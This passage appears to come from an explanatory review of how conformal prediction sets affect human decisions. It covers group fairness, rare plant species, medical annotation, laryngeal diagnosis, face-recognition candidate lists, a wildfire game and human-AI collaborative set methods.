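With nearly equal sizes, the sets missed the true label for 14.3% of older people and 5.4% of younger people. Compared with equal coverage, the older group lost about three percentage points of coverage. That is only three photographs out of 91, so the exact figure means little, but the direction follows from the method, because when a model is worse on one group, sets of equal size will miss more of that group's true labels. The loss matters most under strict use, but it also mattered in the advisory human trials because participants took roughly 88% to 97% of their answers from the conformal sets.

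These figures also give a reason to doubt the human result for older people. For photographs of unknown age, separate calibration barely changed the sets that Liu and colleagues built. The average size fell from 2.72 labels to 2.60, and coverage stayed close to 90%. Yet in the human trials, the odds ratio for photographs of unknown age fell from 1.06 to 0.91, almost the same drop as for older people. If the human trials used similar sets, a drop of that size can occur without larger sets.

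Judging a method only by how evenly it benefits different groups can favor one that helps every group less. The nearly equal sets spread their benefit slightly more evenly than ordinary sets, but the language model was less accurate with them in all four age groups. They achieved equality partly by lengthening the lists of the group that had short ones. The method in the last row of the table calibrates labels of similar difficulty together, regardless of group. It gave higher accuracy than ordinary sets in all four groups but scored worse on evenness.

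A direct test of the effect of set size would hold coverage fixed and add wrong labels to the prediction sets of randomly chosen cases from each group. Liu and colleagues leave this causal question to future work.

### Rare plants and animals

Rare classes pose the same problem on a larger scale. Ding and colleagues studied two photo collections, one of 1,081 plant species and one of 8,142 species of plants, animals and other organisms. A few species account for most of the photos, so ordinary sets can reach 90% coverage while missing rare species almost every time. This matters to ecologists because many threatened plants are among the rare species.

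The table compares the methods at a 90% coverage level on the plant collection. Average species coverage counts every species equally, no matter how few photographs it has.

| Sets | Average size | Coverage over all photographs | Average species coverage | Species with coverage of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.57 | 90.7% | 52.5% | 421 |
| Class by class | 780 | 91.2% | 97.6% | 0 |
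| Adjusted for rarity | 2.57 | 90.2% | 75.5% | 180 |

Class-by-class coverage improves coverage of rare species by listing almost three quarters of all species for a typical photograph. The calibration data had no photographs of 105 species, so those species appear in every set. On the larger collection, the average set grew from 10.9 to 7,430 labels.

The third method divides the model's probability for each species by how common that species is in the training data, so a rare species can enter a set with a low probability and a common one needs a higher probability than before. If the model's probabilities are correct, this gives the highest possible coverage, averaged across species, for a given average set size. The method still fails for some species, such as the shrub *Abeliophyllum distichum*, which has only four photographs in the collection. Neither the ordinary nor the adjusted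 sets ever included it when it was the right answer. The class-by-class sets always included it, but they contained 784 species.

Another method moves each species' threshold most of the way from the ordinary value to the class-by-class value. Stopping just short of the class-by-class value cuts the average plant set from 780 labels to 7.6. A threshold of exactly 1 includes a species even at zero probability, so lowering it slightly removes the hundreds of species to which the model assigns almost no probability.

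### Who could use a list of 780 species?

Ding and colleagues did not test any people. The two simulated users described earlier are the extreme cases. One always recognises the true label when it is listed, and so becomes more accurate with any rise in coverage. The other guesses at random, so adding a wrong label to a set that already contains the true one always lowers that user's accuracy.

Most real users under strict use should fall between the two. A plant enthusiast can do better than guessing by comparing a photograph with reference pictures, but not reliably for hundreds of species. Accuracy can also fall outside this range. Someone who regularly mistakes one species for another can do worse than chance, and under advisory use a person may correctly name a species that the set omits.

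For the user who always recognises the right plant, class-by-class coverage raises accuracy over all photographs only slightly, from 90.7% to 91.2%, but raises accuracy averaged over species from 52.5% to 97.6%. The random guesser's accuracy is roughly the coverage divided by the average set size. Over all photographs, class-by-class coverage lowers it from about 58% to about 0.1%.

Ding and colleagues' mixed users recognise the right label in a share γ of cases and guess in the rest. If every set had the average size m, their accuracy would be:

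coverage × (γ + (1 − γ)/m)

With the plant figures, class-by-class sets beat ordinary ones over all photographs only if γ is above about 99%. If every species counts equally, the break-even point is nearer 40%, and lower still if rare plants tend to have larger ordinary sets. These figures are rough because actual set sizes vary, but the difference between them is large. Class-by-class sets could suit a botanist who is searching for rare species and can check candidates well, but be nearly useless to a walker who wants to name common flowers.

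In simulations on both collections, limited to species with enough test photographs, class-by-class sets did well only when γ was high. Ordinary and rarity-adjusted sets did well across all the mixtures. The rarity-adjusted sets improved results for the worst-served species but slightly worsened them for the best-served ones. Counting the effort of searching long lists would make the class-by-class sets look worse.

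Whether a stronger guarantee improves decisions depends on how much coverage it adds and how much accuracy people lose on the longer lists. For photographs of older people, equalizing coverage across groups raised it by about 5% in relative terms, so a relative drop of about 5% in how well people pick from the lists would cancel the gain under strict use. For the average plant species, class-by-class calibration raised coverage by 86%, so people could lose much more accuracy before the gain disappeared. But only people who can find one species among hundreds would benefit, and nobody has measured how many can.

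## Does the pattern hold for professionals and for other tasks?

Most of the experiments described so far used online workers in place of experts. A botanist might search a long list of species far better than these workers. Hullman and colleagues consider it an open question how experts' knowledge interacts with the design of the sets.

If professionals are more accurate without help, they should do best with larger sets, as the simulated experts did. They may also dismiss implausible options quickly, so extra labels would do them little harm. But when specialists do make mistakes, they are probably confusing options that look very similar, which a model is likely to list together. Professionals may be more or less willing than online workers to follow a list. A doctor responsible for the outcome may overrule it more readily, but a busy doctor who has seen the tool succeed many times may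 stop checking.

### Medical annotators with ten suggestions

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, tested lists on people with medical training. Participants had to find the clinical terms in doctors' notes and match each one to a concept in a vocabulary of more than 400,000. This takes medical knowledge. For example, "MS" can mean mitral stenosis, multiple sclerosis, mental status or medical student. Of the 18 participants, 14 were third- or fourth-year medical students, though Levy and colleagues refer to the whole group as clinicians.

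In the first stage, five people had only a search tool. The other 13 also saw ten suggested labels whenever they highlighted a term. Six saw the model's ordinary lists, and seven saw weakened lists, from which the researchers had removed the correct label for a quarter of the terms that did not directly match an entry in the vocabulary. The ordinary lists contained a correct label 83% of the time and the weakened lists 73%. The experiment therefore varied the lists' coverage but kept their length at ten.

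The table shows how often people searched beyond the list and how often they found a term and labelled it correctly. The accuracy figures are medians in the second row and averages in the third.

| Terms | Searched: ordinary list | Searched: weakened list | Correct: no list | Correct: ordinary list | Correct: weakened list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lists had the label | 17% | 17% | – | – | – |
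| The model missed the label | 85% | 82% | 52% | 49% | 48% |
| Researchers removed the label from the weakened list | 15% | 73% | 76% | 76% | 53% |

When the model itself missed the correct label, people usually noticed and were about as accurate as those without a list. When the researchers removed a correct label that the model had found, people with the list did 23 points worse than those without one. Everyone saw the same terms, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. Some people accepted a close but incorrect label, such as "ultrasonography" for an echocardiogram.

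The groups were small, but this is better evidence that a list can mislead people than the three images in the experiment by Babbar and colleagues. It also suggests that the harm depends on which cases have the correct label missing from the list. These participants had learned which kinds of term the model tended to get wrong, and they were less likely to search when they expected the model to succeed. Ordinary failures should therefore do less harm than the artificial ones, as long as the model keeps failing on the cases where people expect it to.

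Across all terms, median accuracy was 80% with the ordinary lists and 76% without a list, a difference that was not statistically significant. The clearest benefit was speed, as the median time to label a term was three seconds with either kind of list and six seconds without one.

In the second stage, the system marked many terms in advance and filled in a single label for each. When that label was wrong, the median participant accepted it unchanged 17% of the time. Individual rates ranged from 8% to 58% and had no clear relation to the person's accuracy in the first stage. Flagging some labels as low-confidence made no noticeable difference.

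The two stages don't show whether a list is better than a single suggestion, because they used different notes, the filled-in labels mostly covered easier terms, and people in the second stage could still open the list. The list always had ten suggestions, so the study also can't show whether five or twenty would have worked better.

### Specialists with one main suggestion

Professionals can also follow advice too little. Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians, from trainees to chief physicians, for *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*. Each clinician listened to voice recordings from 25 people and classified each voice as healthy or as having one of six causes of hoarseness. One to two weeks later, they reviewed the same cases with a card that gave an AI model's top category and the reasons for it.

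The clinicians' accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%, as they corrected 99 wrong answers and abandoned 43 right ones. Their accuracy rose by 14.7 points on cases where the model was right and fell by 8.7 points where it was wrong. Together, these changes imply that the model was right in about 67% of the assessments, so the clinicians would have been about 10 points more accurate if they had always copied it. No group did a second review without the card, so some of the changes may have come from looking at a case again.

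These specialists were right only half the time without help, and in the simulations, experts with accuracy that low did best with smaller sets. The argument that professionals need larger sets does not fit them, because it assumes that professionals are usually right unaided.

The card in Hou and colleagues' study showed how many of the model's repeated readings of the recordings favoured each category, so clinicians could see the runners-up. But the researchers did not vary the number of categories shown.

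Their model also produced a separate cancer alert, which flagged a patient if at least two sevenths of the readings favoured a precancerous or malignant lesion, even if another category had more support. The alert caught 30 of the 35 patients with these lesions in the test set, compared with 26 for the preferred category alone. False alarms rose from 15% to about 21% of the other patients. The alert resembles using a lower threshold to add one dangerous label to a short set. When missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm, the best set may be longer than the one that gives the highest accuracy. The clinicians did not see the alert, so its effect on their decisions is unknown.

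*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* applied three conformal methods to three models and compared the resulting sets with the labels that several experts had given to the same images of cell samples. The conformal sets reliably contained the true class but often added classes that the experts considered unlikely. Specialists might easily ignore these additions, or they might waste time ruling them out. The comparison can't show which, because it measures how well the sets match the experts' labels, not how well anyone decides with them. The researchers also measured set size only as an outcome and didn't vary it to see its effect on people.

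### Long lists of faces

Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) did vary the length of the candidate list in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*. They tested inexperienced people in one experiment and professional face reviewers in another. These reviewers compare a photograph of an unknown person with candidates from a database search. With lists of 100 faces, both groups found the right person less often, picked the wrong person more often, and were slower and less confident than with shorter lists.

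Longer lists therefore reduced accuracy even among experienced people. Correct answers tended to come quickly, which suggests that people who failed to find a match turned to guessing and often made errors. A longer list gives someone who is guessing more wrong faces to choose from.

A longer list from the same search contains the right person at least as often, which may make up for the extra mistakes, so this result doesn't show that investigators should use short lists. The task also differs from choosing a label, because every face is a new picture to examine, whereas a doctor already knows what "benign lesion" means. And 100 faces is far more than most prediction sets contain, so the result is weak evidence about whether to show a doctor two diagnoses or five.

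### Restricting moves in a game

In their 2025 wildfire game, Straitouri and colleagues did vary the restriction at random. Players saw a forest of 100 tiles and chose one burning tile to extinguish at each step. The AI agent rated the moves from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the system allowed only those within ε of the top rating. Each player played ten games, with different values of ε.

Players performed best with ε between about 0.08 and 0.12. The reward is roughly minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so these players lost about 30% fewer tiles than those who chose freely. By the same calculation, the AI agent alone would lose about 28% fewer. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from ruling out moves that the agent rated as poor, and the players' own choices added a little more.

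The players' small advantage over the agent was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but it may really be a little smaller, because the researchers found the best range of ε in the same data they used to measure the advantage. The advantage over free choice is much too large for this to matter.

The system also gave a small random boost to the rating of every move except the best. This makes average performance change gradually as ε changes, so results at one setting help predict results at nearby ones. A search can test a few widely spaced settings, discard the ranges that perform badly and concentrate on the rest.

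The comparison with prediction sets has limits. A move can be slightly worse than the best one without being wrong, so coverage has no exact equivalent. The number of allowed moves also changed with the state of the fire, so the experiment varied how strict the system was rather than how many options it listed. The players were again online workers, and nobody has shown that the same setting would suit firefighters.

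### When people answer first

In all the systems described so far, the model builds the set without using the person's opinion. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, use people's first answers to decide whose votes to count. For each image, their algorithm drops anyone whose first answer is outside the conformal set. It then picks the label in the set that the remaining answers best support, and keeps the people whose answers would be likely if that label were true.

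This improved accuracy in simulations based on answers people had already given about photographs. The derivation assumes that people make independent mistakes, which is doubtful when the same blurry photograph misleads everyone. Paat and Shen ran no new experiment with people, so their results don't show how a group would choose from longer or shorter sets.

In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), the person proposes a set of labels and the model edits it. The designer limits how often the model may remove a true label that the person proposed, and how often it may fail to add one that the person missed. Noorani and colleagues proved that the smallest sets meeting both limits use two thresholds, one for labels the person proposed and one for the rest.

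In the earlier case, labels A to E have probabilities of 0.62, 0.21, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.03. Suppose a label the person proposes needs a probability of at least 0.04 to stay, and any other label needs at least 0.25 to enter. If the person proposes B and D, the final set is A, B and D. It includes D but not C, although the model gives C a higher probability, because the person's proposal counts as evidence. An ordinary conformal set could not include D without C.

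In the paper's tests, the joint sets could be smaller than the person's or the model's own sets, have higher coverage, or both. The tests did not measure which label a person finally chooses, so they can't show whether smaller joint sets lead to better decisions.

### Several rounds with the same person

A later paper, *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), did measure people's final answers, and it extended the method to conversations. The thresholds change after each problem. If the model's set omits a true label, the relevant threshold rises and later sets include more labels. Otherwise, the threshold falls slightly. With a 5% error target, each error raises the threshold 19 times as much as each error-free problem lowers it, so the long-run error rate can't stay above 5%. This holds even if people change their behaviour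 as they get used to the system.

In the experiment, 50 online workers each did 20 trials. They saw a cluttered image for one second and estimated how many shapes of a given kind it contained, answering with a range of three consecutive numbers. They then saw an AI assistant's set, viewed the image again for half a second and revised their range. After receiving a second set, they gave a final range. An answer counted as correct if the range contained the true number.

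The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three assistants with different error targets. With one assistant, people whose first range contained the true number dropped that number in 35.3% of trials where the assistant's set left it out, and in 5.1% of trials where the set included it. With another, people whose first range was wrong ended with a correct one in 35.8% of trials where the assistant's set included the true number, and in 6.4% where it didn't.

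These gaps probably overstate the sets' influence, because images that are hard for the assistant may also make people less sure of their answers. The first figure also rests on very few trials. With a 5% error target and about 333 trials, the assistant should have made this kind of error about 17 times, and 6 out of 17 is 35.3%.

The comparison between assistants is fairer because assignment was random. People abandoned correct answers more often when the assistant was allowed to remove more of them, and recovered from wrong answers more often when it had to supply the missing number more often. But the experiment varied error targets, not set size, so it can't separate the effect of larger sets from that of higher coverage. It also tested only two levels of each target, so it can't show whether accuracy would eventually fall as the sets grew.

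The same paper includes a test on a medical task, but with a language model in place of the doctor. The model's choices were based only on a synthetic patient record and another language model's output, so the result is not evidence about how clinicians use prediction sets of any size.
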